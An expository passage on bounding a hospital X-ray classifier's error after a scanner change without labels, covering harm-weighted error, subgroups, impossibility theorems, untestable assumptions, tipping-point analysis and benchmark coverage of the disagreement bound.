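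A hospital that wants one number instead of two can weight the errors by the harm they do. Suppose its doctors judge that missing one sick patient is as bad as calling back ten healthy ones. The harm-weighted error is then

10 × (share of images that are missed patients) + (share of images that are false alarms)

The table applies it to five possible scenarios for the new scanner, each with a prevalence of 10% and compatible with the bound of 0.119.

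| New scanner | Missed, of 2,000 sick | False alarms, of 18,000 healthy | Total error | Sensitivity | Harm-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 1,404 | 8.0% | 90% | 0.17 |
| More false alarms | 200 | 2,180 | 11.9% | 90% | 0.21 |
| Faint signs lost | 800 | 1,404 | 11.0% | 60% | 0.47 |
| Scores lower for everyone | 1,000 | 594 | 8.0% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Nothing flagged | 2,000 | 0 | 10.0% | 0% | 1.00 |

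Of the four changes, the one with the highest total error does the least harm. In the worst case the bound allows, the classifier misses all 2,000 sick patients and wrongly flags 380 healthy people. Its harm-weighted error is then about 1.02, six times the level on the old scanner.

The weight of ten is a value judgment, and doctors or patients may disagree about it. But some comparisons hardly depend on the exact weight. The extra false alarms in the second row do less harm than the lower scores in the fourth if one miss counts for at least about two false alarms, and few people would choose a lower weight for a serious disease.

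Flores and colleagues connect the weight to the cut-off. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should follow up whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Their version of net benefit, a measure from research on medical decisions, then counts each sick patient the classifier finds as 1 and each healthy patient it clears as 1/10. At a fixed prevalence, it ranks the five rows exactly as the harm-weighted error does. They point out that plain accuracy is the special case in which both mistakes are equally bad, which is rarely true in real decisions.

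### How doctors use the output

Some systems turn a classifier's score into a yes-or-no flag, but others show the doctor the score as a probability or use it to sort images so that radiologists read the most urgent first. The last two uses depend on more than whether the score is above or below the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.50 and the scores of sick patients drop from about 0.95 to about 0.55 on the new scanner. Every flag stays the same, and so does the total error. But a doctor who reads "55%" may wait where "95%" would have led to an immediate biopsy, and in a sorted list these patients may now wait behind healthy people with higher scores. For a displayed probability, the relevant measure is calibration, which means that a score of 30% corresponds to a 30% chance of disease. Flores and colleagues note that calibration alone isn't enough. A program that gives every patient the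 average prevalence as a score is perfectly calibrated but can't tell sick patients from healthy ones.

They also show that the hospital needs calibration only near the probability at which doctors act, provided that probability and the prevalence are fixed. If the prevalence may change, it needs calibration over a wider range, because the same image then corresponds to a different probability of disease. Under a pure label shift, the hospital can correct a score by multiplying the odds of disease by the ratio of the new to the old prevalence odds. A score of 30% at a prevalence of 10% becomes about 17% at 5%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which is about software that helps doctors find early cancer in the esophagus, lists recalibration, the choice of cut-off and the assessment of performance as three steps that a change in prevalence affects.

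The limit also depends on who reads the image after the classifier. A radiologist who reads every image may catch what the device misses, so a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% may lead to few extra missed diagnoses. If the device clears images as normal without a radiologist, the same drop doubles the number of sick patients sent home. Dolin and colleagues add that hospitals should track what happens afterwards, including changes in treatment, delays and patient outcomes.

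### Groups inside the average

The same arithmetic applies to small groups as to sick patients. If a group makes up a share g of the patients, a total error of at most U limits the group's error rate only to U / g. For a group of 5%, or 1,000 of the hospital's 20,000 patients, this is again no limit, because U / g is at least 100%.

The bound of 0.119 allows up to 2,380 errors among the 20,000 patients. If the classifier keeps its earlier error rate of 8% on 19,000 of them, it makes 1,520 mistakes there, so it could misread 860 of the 1,000 patients in the remaining group, or 86%, and stay within the bound. If its error rate on the 19,000 falls to 7.2%, it could misread everyone in the group. These might be patients with a metal implant, for example, or children, whose images the new scanner may process differently.

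Averages in real data do hide groups on which a model does poorly, though seldom such extreme ones. Wang (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, grouped patients by how likely a diagnosis was before the X-ray, given their clinical context. Models tended to do worse on patients with a high prior probability. These patients are also the most likely to be sick, so if a hospital starts to receive more of them, the potential harm is greater than its average error suggests.

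### Bounds for other measures

The reply to these objections is that Rosenfeld and Garg proved their bound for total error, but the same steps work for other measures if the hospital rebuilds each part of the method.

For the harm-weighted error, the critic's answers would again stand in for the true labels, but a disagreement would have a weight of ten when the critic answers "diseased" and the classifier "healthy", and a weight of one the other way round. The assumption would become that the true labels raise the harm-weighted error no more than the critic does. The original assumption doesn't imply this, because the true labels could differ from the classifier's answers less often than the critic's do, but in the direction with the higher weight. Each image could also move the total ten times as far, so the sampling term would grow from 0.019 to 0.19, which is more than the harm-weighted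 error on the old scanner.

For sensitivity, the critic would search for a rule under which the classifier misses as many sick patients as possible on the new images. On the old scanner, missed patients made up 1% of the images. Even if the critic found no additional misses, the sampling term would raise that to 2.9%, and at a prevalence of 10% the guaranteed sensitivity would be 71%. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, one that accounts for how rare misses are would give a much smaller term. The hospital would still need a lower limit on the target prevalence to convert the miss rate into a sensitivity, and evidence for a new assumption about misses. Rosenfeld and Garg's results on their image collections cover only total error.

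Reweighting methods extend more easily to measures other than total error, because the source images have labels and the hospital can use them to compute sensitivity or harm-weighted error too. But Leest and colleagues note that such methods commonly assume the relation between input and answer hasn't changed. A sensitivity estimate would rely on the same assumption, which would fail if the new images no longer showed faint signs of disease.

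For a known group, the hospital could apply the whole method to that group's images if it had a record of who belongs to the group, labeled source images from its members, and a critic trained on them. With 1,000 source and 1,000 target images, the sampling term is 0.087, so a source error of 0.08 and a discrepancy of 0.02 would give a bound of 0.187. If the hospital checks 20 such groups and wants an overall risk of 5%, it has to run each check at 0.25%, which raises the bound to 0.222. The device would then fail the check in every group even if nothing had gone wrong. Pouget and colleagues suggest that calibrating within each group can help if all the new patients come from groups already in the source data.

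Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved a limit for a related problem, in which a program returns a list of plausible answers that should include the correct one for, say, 90% of the patients in every class. The average can reach 90% even if the lists often omit the correct answer for patients in a rare class. Without an assumption linking source and target, two populations can produce the same unlabeled data but need different cut-offs for the same class. A program that meets the 90% target for that class in both populations must return needlessly long lists in one of them. Returning every answer for every patient always meets the target, but it is no more useful than an X-ray classifier that flags everybody.

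None of these versions covers a subgroup that nobody thought to specify. Dolin and colleagues describe the search for one as an optimization problem of finding the subgroup, above a minimum size, in which performance fell the most. Measuring that drop requires labels from before and after the change, and they list the search as an open problem.

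## Assumptions that unlabeled data cannot test

Every bound so far, whether on total error, sensitivity or subgroup errors, depends on an assumption about labels that the hospital doesn't have. The hospital can't test that assumption with unlabeled data before trusting the 11.9%, whichever method it uses.

### Two worlds with the same images

In two hypothetical versions of the hospital, the new scanner produces the same 20,000 images and the classifier gives each image the same score. In one version, doctors define the disease as they always have, and the classifier does exactly as well as it did on the old scanner. In the other, a revised guideline takes effect the week the scanner arrives, and small shadows that used to count as normal now count as disease. Such a shadow is the only finding in 1,400 of the images. The classifier flags 200 of these, which would have been false alarms under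 the old definition, and misses the other 1,200.

| 20,000 images from the new scanner | Old definition | Revised definition |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Diseased and not flagged | 200 | 1,400 |
| Healthy and flagged | 1,404 | 1,204 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 16,596 | 15,396 |
| Images flagged | 3,204 | 3,204 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 59% |
| True error | 8.0% | 13.0% |
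| Label-free bound | 11.9% | 11.9% |

The argument runs as follows.

1. The hospital computes the bound from the labeled source images, the unlabeled target images, the classifier, and the settings for training the critic.
2. All of these are the same under both definitions. The critic learns from the classifier's answers, not from the correct ones.
3. The same computation on the same data gives the same result. If the critic's training starts from random values, the possible results and their probabilities are the same.
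4. The true error is 8.0% under the old definition and 13.0% under the revised one.
5. So any rule that uses only these data must treat both cases alike. If it clears the device, it makes a false clearance under the revised definition. If it stops the device, it withdraws a classifier that works as well as ever under the old one.

The claim that the data are the same is the most open to doubt. A new guideline may change which patients doctors send for an X-ray, which would change the images after some months. But an image already taken doesn't change when doctors redefine the disease. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why a label-free monitor can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of the inputs the same. Every statistic the monitor computes is a function of the inputs, so the distribution of that statistic stays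 the same too. In the paper's tests on two kinds of decision system, changing only the relation between inputs and outcomes moved every substitute measure by exactly zero. This result follows from the reasoning above, so the tests mostly confirm it.

The revised definition changes the correct answer for only 7% of the images. It is therefore far from the worst possible labeling, which Rosenfeld and Garg would say never occurs because accuracy on new data would then be exactly 0%.

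A better objection is that the same argument would discredit labeled tests. A classifier that passed one last month could fail today because somebody changed the definition this morning, yet nobody concludes that labeled tests are worthless. Rosenfeld and Garg refer to Hume when they mention this problem of trusting a method because it has worked so far. The objection is right that the argument doesn't make the revised definition likely. The argument shows only that the reason for dismissing that definition has to come from outside the images. Sometimes that reason is easy to find, since the hospital can look up whether the guideline changed. A scanner that smooths away faint signs of disease can produce the same pair of worlds, but it leaves no such record.

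### What the theorems prove

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), which introduced average thresholded confidence. They assume that the full source distribution p(x, y) and the full distribution of target inputs q(x) are known, as if from infinitely many images. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can then be determined if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible relation q(y|x) between target inputs and answers.

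Anyone who knows q(x) and q(y|x) can calculate the error of any classifier. Conversely, suppose the available knowledge allows two candidates for q(y|x) that differ on some images. Take a classifier that outputs "healthy" wherever disease is more probable under the first candidate than under the second, and "diseased" wherever it is less probable. This classifier has a higher error under the first candidate, so the available knowledge doesn't determine its error.

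The proof constructs a classifier to suit the two candidates, so it doesn't show that every classifier's error is undetermined. For example, if the revised definition had moved 700 flagged and 700 unflagged images from healthy to diseased, the X-ray classifier would have had 700 fewer false alarms and 700 more misses, with the same total error. The table shows how the actual revision affected the error.

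Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Suppose the classifier flagged 28% of the new images instead of 16%, and the hospital knew that the cause was either a covariate shift or a label shift, but not which. This example uses the flag as the only input to keep the arithmetic short.

- Under a covariate shift, a flag means what it meant before. About 44% of flagged images and 1.2% of unflagged ones are errors, for a total of 13.1%.
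- Under a label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the extra flags mean that prevalence has risen to about 25%. The total error is 8.3%.

The first figure is above the 12% threshold and the second is below it, though the flags are identical. Garg and colleagues give a similar example in which a single measurement follows a bell curve in each class. They state that the two assumptions lead to different errors for every classifier, but this is true only of most classifiers. The difference between the two errors has opposite signs for a program that always answers "healthy" and one that always answers "diseased", so some classifier in between has the same error under both assumptions.

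Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) had earlier asked a related question in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They studied algorithms that learn a new classifier from labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and considered three assumptions:

- covariate shift
- similar inputs, meaning that source and target give nearly the same weight to every region where two classifiers of the chosen type can disagree
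- a good joint classifier, meaning that some classifier of that type has a low error on source and target combined

Earlier work had shown that learning is possible when source and target inputs are similar and a single classifier works well on both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift can't replace either assumption. For any tolerance, however small, there are source and target input distributions on which every learning algorithm can fail, regardless of the number of cases. For each algorithm and number of cases, some true labeling rule satisfies covariate shift and the remaining assumption to within that tolerance, yet the algorithm's target error is at least 50% with probability at least 50%. The version without similar inputs requires the classifiers to behave like a sliding cut-off on some region, while the version without a good joint classifier requires only that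 the variety of classifiers is small compared with the number of possible inputs.

The proof again compares two labeling rules that agree on all source cases and give opposite answers on all target cases, so any classifier's target error rates under the two rules add up to 100%. Ben-David and colleagues were writing about learning, but the construction also limits error bounds for a fixed classifier. If the classifier's target error is 13% under one rule, it is 87% under the other, and a bound that holds under both must be at least 87%. One of the two error rates is always at least 50%, so no bound that holds under both rules can be below 50%.

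Covariate shift, the assumption that the relation between input and answer stays the same, holds here because no case appears in both source and target. In one example from Ben-David and colleagues, the source cases sit at the odd positions on a line and are all healthy, while the target cases sit at the even positions and are all diseased. A simple cut-off can hardly tell the two sets apart, yet a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on almost all of the target. They point out that when no input occurs in both samples, any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. The same is true of real images, because two X-rays are practically never identical pixel for pixel. Even the hospital's revised definition is consistent with covariate shift if no image could have come from both scanners. The hospital needs images that look alike to have the same answer on both scanners,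 and covariate shift doesn't guarantee that.

Unlabeled data can still be useful despite the theorems. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which unlabeled target cases provably help and can make up most of the sample. They also show that even under very strong assumptions, the required number of cases can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

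Work from 2025 and 2026 reached the same conclusion. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis, states that accurately estimating a model's loss of performance is infeasible without further assumptions. Han and colleagues' result on lists of plausible answers holds even with unlimited unlabeled data and for randomized rules. Their proof keeps the target images fixed and changes only whether a class occurs in one region of them.

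Han and colleagues note that guarantees remain possible under covariate shift, label shift or a limit on how far the joint distribution can move, because each of these assumptions excludes some of the possibilities that fit the data. They also mention testable learning, a line of work from 2024 that gives guarantees when the source and target samples pass a particular test. Both versions of the hospital would get the same result on such a test, so a guarantee of this kind also needs an assumption about the labels that excludes one of them.

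### Assumptions that would be enough

The practical question is therefore which assumption to make. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists two that researchers have used: that the share of each class in the new data is known, and that the classifier is calibrated on the new data. Garg and colleagues proved that average thresholded confidence works in a toy problem with one reliable feature and one misleading feature, when the shift changes only how often the second feature misleads. In X-rays, the misleading feature might be a marker that technicians usually place on images of very sick patients.

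| Assumption | What the hospital could then do | How the new scanner could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The relation between image and answer is unchanged, and old images cover the new ones | Reweight the source cases | No old image resembles the new ones, or the definition changed |
| Diseased and healthy patients each look as before | Estimate prevalence, then error | The scanner changes how disease looks |
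| Scores are calibrated on the new images | Read the accuracy off the average confidence | Scores drop for sick patients |
| Only the frequency of a misleading feature changed | Use average thresholded confidence | Contrast, noise and resolution changed too |
| The critic does at least as badly as the truth | Compute the disagreement bound | A linear critic can't represent the change |

Leest and colleagues say that research on estimating performance without labels has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change comes from. They are working on cases in which the population and the quality of the data change at the same time. A hospital may face this harder problem when a new scanner arrives together with new patients.

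### What the hospital can check without labels

Unlabeled data or the device's documents can contain signs that an assumption is doubtful, but finding none doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

**Overlap of source and target inputs.** Labels from the old scanner are most informative about new images that resemble old ones. The lecture *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions* (Feng and Tian, 2024) gives an example in which the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the target inputs evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer changes at 1/2. The usual distance between the two sets is 1/2, which is large, but the target error is at most twice the source error because no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source.

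The same reasoning works for images. If the correct answer for each image hasn't changed and no kind of image is more than r times as common on the new scanner, the target error is at most r times the source error. With r = 1.5, the hospital's 8% error could rise to at most 12%. But if the new scanner leaves recognizable noise on every image, it produces images that never occurred before, so no finite r exists and the bound no longer limits the error.

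The hospital can estimate the overlap between old (source) and new (target) images with the domain classifier that Mishra and Liu use. They define the overlap as the region where both kinds of image are common enough. Ideally, they would set this threshold by checking on held-out data that the diagnostic classifier errs no more often on target cases in that region than on source cases. That check requires target labels, so in practice they rely on the domain classifier's probabilities. The hospital also can't detect a new definition of the disease by measuring overlap, and such a definition could change the correct answers even if the old and new images were indistinguishable.

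**A critic with too little to work with.** Rosenfeld and Garg built their validity score on the slow, erratic learning of critics that see too few of the network's internal numbers. After each pass over the data, they record how often the critic agrees with the classifier on source images. The score is

highest agreement ÷ (first agreement + all later changes, up or down, until the highest)

If agreement rises from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.97, the score is 0.97 / (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.02) = 1. If it goes from 0.60 to 0.80, back to 0.70 and then to 0.90, the score is 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.82. When Rosenfeld and Garg accepted critics with lower scores, their error predictions became more accurate, but more of them fell below the true error. They say the score's formula was the first they considered and that better ones probably exist. A low score is a good reason to distrust a bound, but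 a high score means only that the critic could easily copy the classifier on old images. It would be equally high under the old and the revised definition.

Some developers train a network to hide the shift, so that a second program can't tell from the network's internal numbers whether an image belongs to the source or the target. Rosenfeld and Garg tested two versions of this domain-adversarial training, DANN and CDAN. A manufacturer might use it to make a device work on many scanners. It undermines the disagreement bound because any critic can also be used to guess, crudely, whether an image belongs to the source or the target, and a critic with a discrepancy of 0.02 guesses correctly 51% of the time. If training has pushed the accuracy of every critic's guesses down to 51% or less, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.02.

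The hospital would then compute a reassuring 0.02 because of how the network was trained, whatever the correct answers are. The network may have made a faint tumor on the new scanner look like healthy tissue on the old one, and a critic that uses only the network's internal numbers can't separate them again. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from the logic of the bound, and the bound did fall below the true error more often for classifiers trained this way. The hospital can check for this problem without labels or images by asking the manufacturer how it trained the network.

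### Confirming the assumption after labels arrive

Once the target labels exist, the hospital can test the assumption itself. Rosenfeld and Garg do this in an appendix by reversing their proof. If the true discrepancy were larger than the critic's, the measured target error would very probably exceed a certain level. So if it is at or below that level, the assumption holds, with a risk of error of at most δ. The condition is

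measured target error ≤ measured source error + measured discrepancy − √[ 2(n_S + n_T) · log(1/δ) / (n_S · n_T) ]

In the X-ray case, with 20,000 images on each side and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.024, so the test can confirm the assumption only if the measured target error is 7.6% or less. Under the old definition the error is 8.0%, so the test can't confirm the assumption, although it is true because the true discrepancy is zero and the critic's is 0.02. Applying the same inequality in the other direction, the hospital can reject the assumption if the measured error exceeds 12.4%. Under the revised definition the error is 13.0%, so the test would show that the assumption is false, but only after 20,000 diagnoses.

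Rosenfeld and Garg ran the confirmation test on their image collections with δ set to one in a million. They excluded domain-adversarial networks, then dropped shifts with fewer than 500 target cases, which were a little over a fifth of the rest. They confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of the remaining shifts when the critic was given the network's full list of internal numbers, and for 25.7% when it was given only the outputs. This makes sense because critics given more information find larger discrepancies, which leaves a wider margin between them and the true discrepancy.

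The unconfirmed shifts do not refute the assumption, as the hospital's old-definition case illustrates. According to Rosenfeld and Garg, refuting it would take a set of shifts on which the bound failed significantly more often than δ allows, and this never happened in their experiments. They add that enough labeled cases could settle the question for any single shift, because the gap between the two tests shrinks as their number grows. Confirmations on past shifts may make the assumption more believable for the next one, but how much more depends on how similar the shifts are.

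By then, though, the labels give the error directly, and far fewer would be enough. If the device was wrong on 160 of 2,000 randomly chosen new images, Hoeffding's inequality would put its true error below about 10.7% at 95% confidence, with no critic and no assumption about the shift.

### Sensitivity analysis

If the hospital can't test the assumption, it can still ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the decision. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to a classifier's sensitivity.

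The target error equals the source error plus the true discrepancy, so the hospital can calculate the target error for different assumed values of the discrepancy. If the source error is 8% and the error limit is 12%, clearing the device is wrong once the true discrepancy exceeds 4 percentage points, twice the 2 points that the critic found.

| True discrepancy | Compared with the critic's | Target error | Extra errors in 20,000 images | Clearance at 12% |
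|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8% | 0 | right |
| 0.02 | equal | 10% | 400 | right |
| 0.03 | 1.5 times | 11% | 600 | right |
| 0.04 | 2 times | 12% | 800 | right, at the limit |
| 0.05 | 2.5 times | 13% | 1,000 | wrong |
| 0.08 | 4 times | 16% | 1,600 | wrong |

The 8% was measured on a sample. Allowing for sampling error at the 5% level raises it to about 8.9% and lowers the tipping point to about 0.031, which is 1.6 times the critic's figure.

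The staff can now discuss with a radiologist and an engineer whether the new scanner, or anything that changed with it, could have added more than 800 errors per 20,000 images. Some evidence suggests it could, such as the 4.6 percentage point jump in recalls on the newer mammography machine that Kelly and colleagues studied. The hospital would notice a jump like that in its own count of flags, but that count would not reveal 1,200 shadows that nobody used to call disease.

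The answer also depends on the measure, because the clearance looks fairly robust for total error but not at all robust for missed disease. If the scanner only causes misses, the classifier's sensitivity must fall from 90% to 50% before total error reaches 12%, and few radiologists would expect that from a routine upgrade. But if the hospital requires a sensitivity of 85%, 100 extra misses are enough to break the limit, at a true discrepancy of 0.005, a quarter of what the critic found.

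A sensitivity analysis does not give the probability that the device is safe, and it can be abused. A hospital that already knows the tipping point is 0.04 can decide that 0.03 is the worst value it considers plausible. The hospital should therefore write down the plausible range, and its reasons for choosing it, before computing the bound.

### How drug and device trials handle missing outcomes

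Clinical trials have had the same problem for decades, because some patients drop out and researchers never learn how they did. A common analysis assumes that the data are missing at random, meaning that patients who left would have done about as well as patients who stayed and were similar in everything the researchers recorded. The recorded data can't test this assumption, because the patients who left may differ in the outcome that is missing.

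In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, adopted the guideline E9(R1). Under the guideline, researchers should define which treatment effect a trial will estimate, choose a main analysis with stated assumptions, and then examine how much the conclusion depends on them. It singles out missing data because the assumptions about them may be impossible to test. One accepted method is tipping-point analysis, in which researchers assume worse and worse values for the missing outcomes under the new treatment until the trial's conclusion changes, then ask doctors whether outcomes that bad are believable.

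For a device with a yes-or-no outcome, the calculation can be very short. Suppose a trial of an implant has 200 patients and needs 150 successes. Of the 180 patients who came back, 145 (81%) did well. If the other 20 did equally well, they would add 16 successes and the trial would pass with 161. It fails only if at most four of the 20 (20%) did well. A success rate that low is hard to believe if most of them simply moved away, so in that case the implant passes, but it is quite possible if they left because the implant hurt.

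The hospital's figure of 0.04 is a tipping point in the same sense, and trials offer a good model for presenting it. The main difference is how much data is missing. In the implant trial 10% of the outcomes are missing, so even if all 20 missing patients did badly, the success rate would still be 72.5%. In the hospital all the target labels are missing, so the same worst case is a classifier that is wrong about every patient. The trial's doctors also know details about the patients who left, such as their age and how they were doing at the last visit, and they know how the other 180 fared under the same protocol. The hospital has no outcomes from the new scanner, so its staff must base the whole plausible range on other scanners, other hospitals and their own judgment.

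## How much evidence a favorable bound gives

The hospital has no outcomes from its new scanner, but researchers have computed the disagreement bound for dozens of other shifts and compared it with the true error. The bound held on nearly all of them. One could therefore argue for accepting the 11.9% because the bound probably holds on this shift too, even though nobody can check its assumption on this scanner without labels.

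The argument depends on how good that record is and how closely the shift caused by a new X-ray scanner resembles the shifts in it. It also has a gap, because the record shows how often bounds of any size fall below the true error. The hospital would keep the device in use only after a low bound, so it needs to know how often low bounds fall below the true error.

### Coverage and looseness on benchmark images

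Rosenfeld and Garg trained classifiers on their 11 collections of images with five methods: ordinary training, FixMatch and BN-adapt (which also used unlabeled target images), and the domain-adversarial methods DANN and CDAN. For each shift and classifier, they computed the bound with δ at 1%, then used the target labels to check whether the true error exceeded it. Coverage is the share of cases in which it did not. They ran four estimators for comparison: average thresholded confidence, difference of confidences, average confidence, and confidence optimal transport. Average confidence takes the classifier's mean confidence as its accuracy. Confidence optimal transport measures how far the output probabilities on target images are from the source labels.

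| Method | Coverage, other training | Average gap to true error | Coverage, domain-adversarial training | Average gap to true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.0% | 10.9 points | 3.3% | 10.9 points |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 10.6 | 1.7% | 10.8 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.5% | 7.0 | 16.7% | 8.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 28.9% | 6.7 | 13.3% | 8.5 |
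| Disagreement bound, critic sees the outputs | 98.9% | 14.9 | 75.0% | 9.5 |
| Disagreement bound, critic sees all internal numbers | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |

An unbiased estimate of the error would be too low about half the time. These four estimates were too low in 71% to 90% of cases even without domain-adversarial training, so a hospital that treated one as an upper bound would usually be wrong. The disagreement bound did far better. When the critic saw only the outputs, the published percentages are consistent with the error exceeding the bound in just one of 90 cases, and only narrowly. With domain-adversarial training, the error exceeded the same version of the bound in 15 of 60 cases, by almost five points on average.

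A bound can achieve good coverage just by being high. A program that always outputs "the error is at most 100%" has perfect coverage but never clears a device. The average gap of about 15 points therefore matters as much to the hospital as the 98.9% coverage. If the true error on the new scanner were still 8%, a bound with a typical gap would be near 23%, almost twice the threshold. The version with 100% coverage would give a bound near 36%. Many benign shifts would fail such a check, and a hospital with so little room between its source error and its limit would fail it nearly every time.

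Mishra and Liu reran the same experiments in 2025 to test their overlap-aware bound, ODD. It was tighter than the original bound, but coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. ODD missed in six of 91 cases, while a δ of 1% allows for about one miss. In the cases where ODD missed and the older bound held, ODD was on average 2.5 points below the true error. That gap is small, but it is much larger than the 0.1 points between the hospital's bound and its threshold. Mishra and Liu also added a collection of online comments to test the method on text. The classifier's accuracy on the target comments was about 65%. The older bound guaranteed 58% and ODD guaranteed 63%, so both held and ODD was closer.

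### How much of the coverage came from the sampling term

Rosenfeld and Garg also tried the bound without its sampling term, the allowance for chance. Coverage fell from 98.9% to 75.6%, so about 21 of the 90 bounds had held only because of the allowance. The full bound was on average 14.9 points above the true error. Without the allowance, the gap averaged about 5 points, counting shortfalls as negative, so the allowance averaged about 10 points. The figures from Mishra and Liu's rerun give the same result.

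The hospital's allowance is only 1.9 points because it has 20,000 images on each side and accepts a 5% risk. This makes its bound tighter than those in the benchmarks, but gives it less protection if the assumption fails. Suppose the true discrepancy on the new scanner exceeded the critic's by five points. With an allowance of ten points, the bound would still hold and would be counted as a success, even though the assumption had failed. The hospital's 1.9 points would not cover the gap, so it could clear a harmful shift.

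It is hard to tell how often the assumption really failed in the benchmarks. When the bound without the allowance was too low, it fell short by 7.7 points on average. Some of these shortfalls were surely due to chance, because more than a fifth of the shifts had fewer than 500 target images, but others may have been real failures. The 98.9% coverage figure pools large and small samples, so it does not measure coverage at the hospital's sample size.

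Marchant and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiments with the original code and found that, at small values of δ, the bound was too low more often than δ allows, both with the original loss and with their corrected one. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but they had left out the domain-adversarial classifiers that Marchant and colleagues included, which may explain the difference. That explanation would not reassure a hospital that chose a small δ to be careful and did not know how the manufacturer had trained the device.

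Marchant and colleagues also altered up to half of the target images, with a small limit on the change to each pixel, to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. They concluded that the assumption may not always hold in practice. Ordinary differences between scanners are not designed to defeat an error bound, so this experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

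### Tests on medical images

Recent work on medical data has tested estimates and rankings more than upper bounds. Li and colleagues trained a classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion on one collection and tested their estimation tool on seven collections from other institutions. They also tested the tool on programs that outline structures in MRI scans. For stroke lesions, they used 88 scans from one scanner for training and validation and 565 scans from 12 other scanners for testing, which is close to the hospital's situation. They report that, compared with earlier methods, the tool cut estimation error by more than half on the outlining tasks.

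The remaining errors were large for some measures. Averaged over the skin lesions and two collections of small photographs, four versions of their class-by-class adjustment were off by 6 points for the area under the curve and by 27 points for precision, the share of flagged cases that really have the disease. In the invented hospital, 56% of the flags on the old scanner were right. If the estimate for the new scanner were also 56%, an error of 27 points could mean that fewer than 30% of its flags are right. Only seven of the 197 shifts in these classification tests were medical, and the other 190 were artificial corruptions of photographs.

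*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray foundation models by how well they are expected to perform at a new hospital. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on many images and then adapt to particular tasks. The method groups the target images by the model's output probability. In each group, it trains auxiliary classifiers under opposite guesses about the labels and measures how much their results differ, which indicates how mixed the group is. Across three shifts between hospitals, the highest rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which for six models means that only one pair of neighbors was swapped.

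That is useful to a hospital choosing between products, but a ranking does not show whether the best of the six is good enough. All six could have an error above 12% on the new scanner and still be ranked correctly.

### The reference-class objection

The hospital wants to apply a success rate from past shifts to its own shift. But any case belongs to many groups, and the success rate depends on the group chosen. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In Rosenfeld and Garg's results, for example, the bound that uses the outputs held in 98.9% of cases without domain-adversarial training, in 75% of cases with it, and in about 89% of all 150 cases. The figure that applies to the hospital's device depends on how the manufacturer trained it.

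The record includes at most one kind of medical shift, and possibly none. Of the 11 collections, only Camelyon is medical. It contains tissue slides for identifying tumors, with three hospitals as the source and two others as the targets, but it may be missing from the coverage figures. The other ten collections supply 30 shifts, or 90 cases with three training methods, and one miss in 90 gives the published coverage of 98.9%. Adding Camelyon's two shifts would make 96 cases, and no whole number of misses in 96 gives that percentage. The data that Rosenfeld and Garg released, as Mishra and Liu list them, also contain only the other ten collections.

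The 90 cases are not 90 separate trials either, because each of the 30 shifts counts three times, once for each training method. Twelve of the shifts come from the same large photograph collection, ImageNet, and eight more are variants of two related sets of tiny photographs. If the bound holds on one shift, it will probably hold on related ones. For each way of counting trials, the table gives the highest long-run miss rate compatible with one observed miss, at 95% confidence.

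| What counts as one independent trial | Trials | Misses | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of shift and training method | 90 | 1 | 5% |
| Every shift | 30 | 1 | 15% |
| Every collection | 10 | 1 | 39% |

The truth is probably between the extremes, because shifts within a collection differ somewhat. All three rows also incorrectly assume that the hospital's shift is a random draw from the same pool as the benchmark shifts.

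The most serious difference is that benchmark shifts rarely change the labeling rule. In one collection the source images are photographs and the targets are paintings, sketches and clip art, but a sailboat gets the same label in all of them. Mishra and Liu assume that source and target share one rule because, they say, this holds in most practical cases. In medicine the relation between findings and answers does change. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven prediction models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients about equally well, but their probabilities became less accurate, partly because the relation between the predictors and the outcome had changed. A benchmark record without such cases can't show how the bound performs when they occur.

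The bound held on benchmarks even when some classifiers lost as much as 70 points of accuracy. This is evidence that it works for shifts that visibly confuse the classifier, because the critic can then disagree with the classifier on many images, and the bound rises along with the error. It is little evidence that the bound will hold for a new X-ray machine, even though the machine changes images much less than the step from photographs to sketches. A small visible change can still have a large effect on the answers, for example if the machine smooths away faint signs of disease.

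Rosenfeld and Garg added safety margins to the four estimators and applied each margin to a collection they had not used to fit it, which directly tests how well a record carries over. Margins meant to miss 1% of shifts missed between 2.2% and 4.4%. That was only a change from one benchmark collection to another, and going from photographs to X-rays is a larger change.

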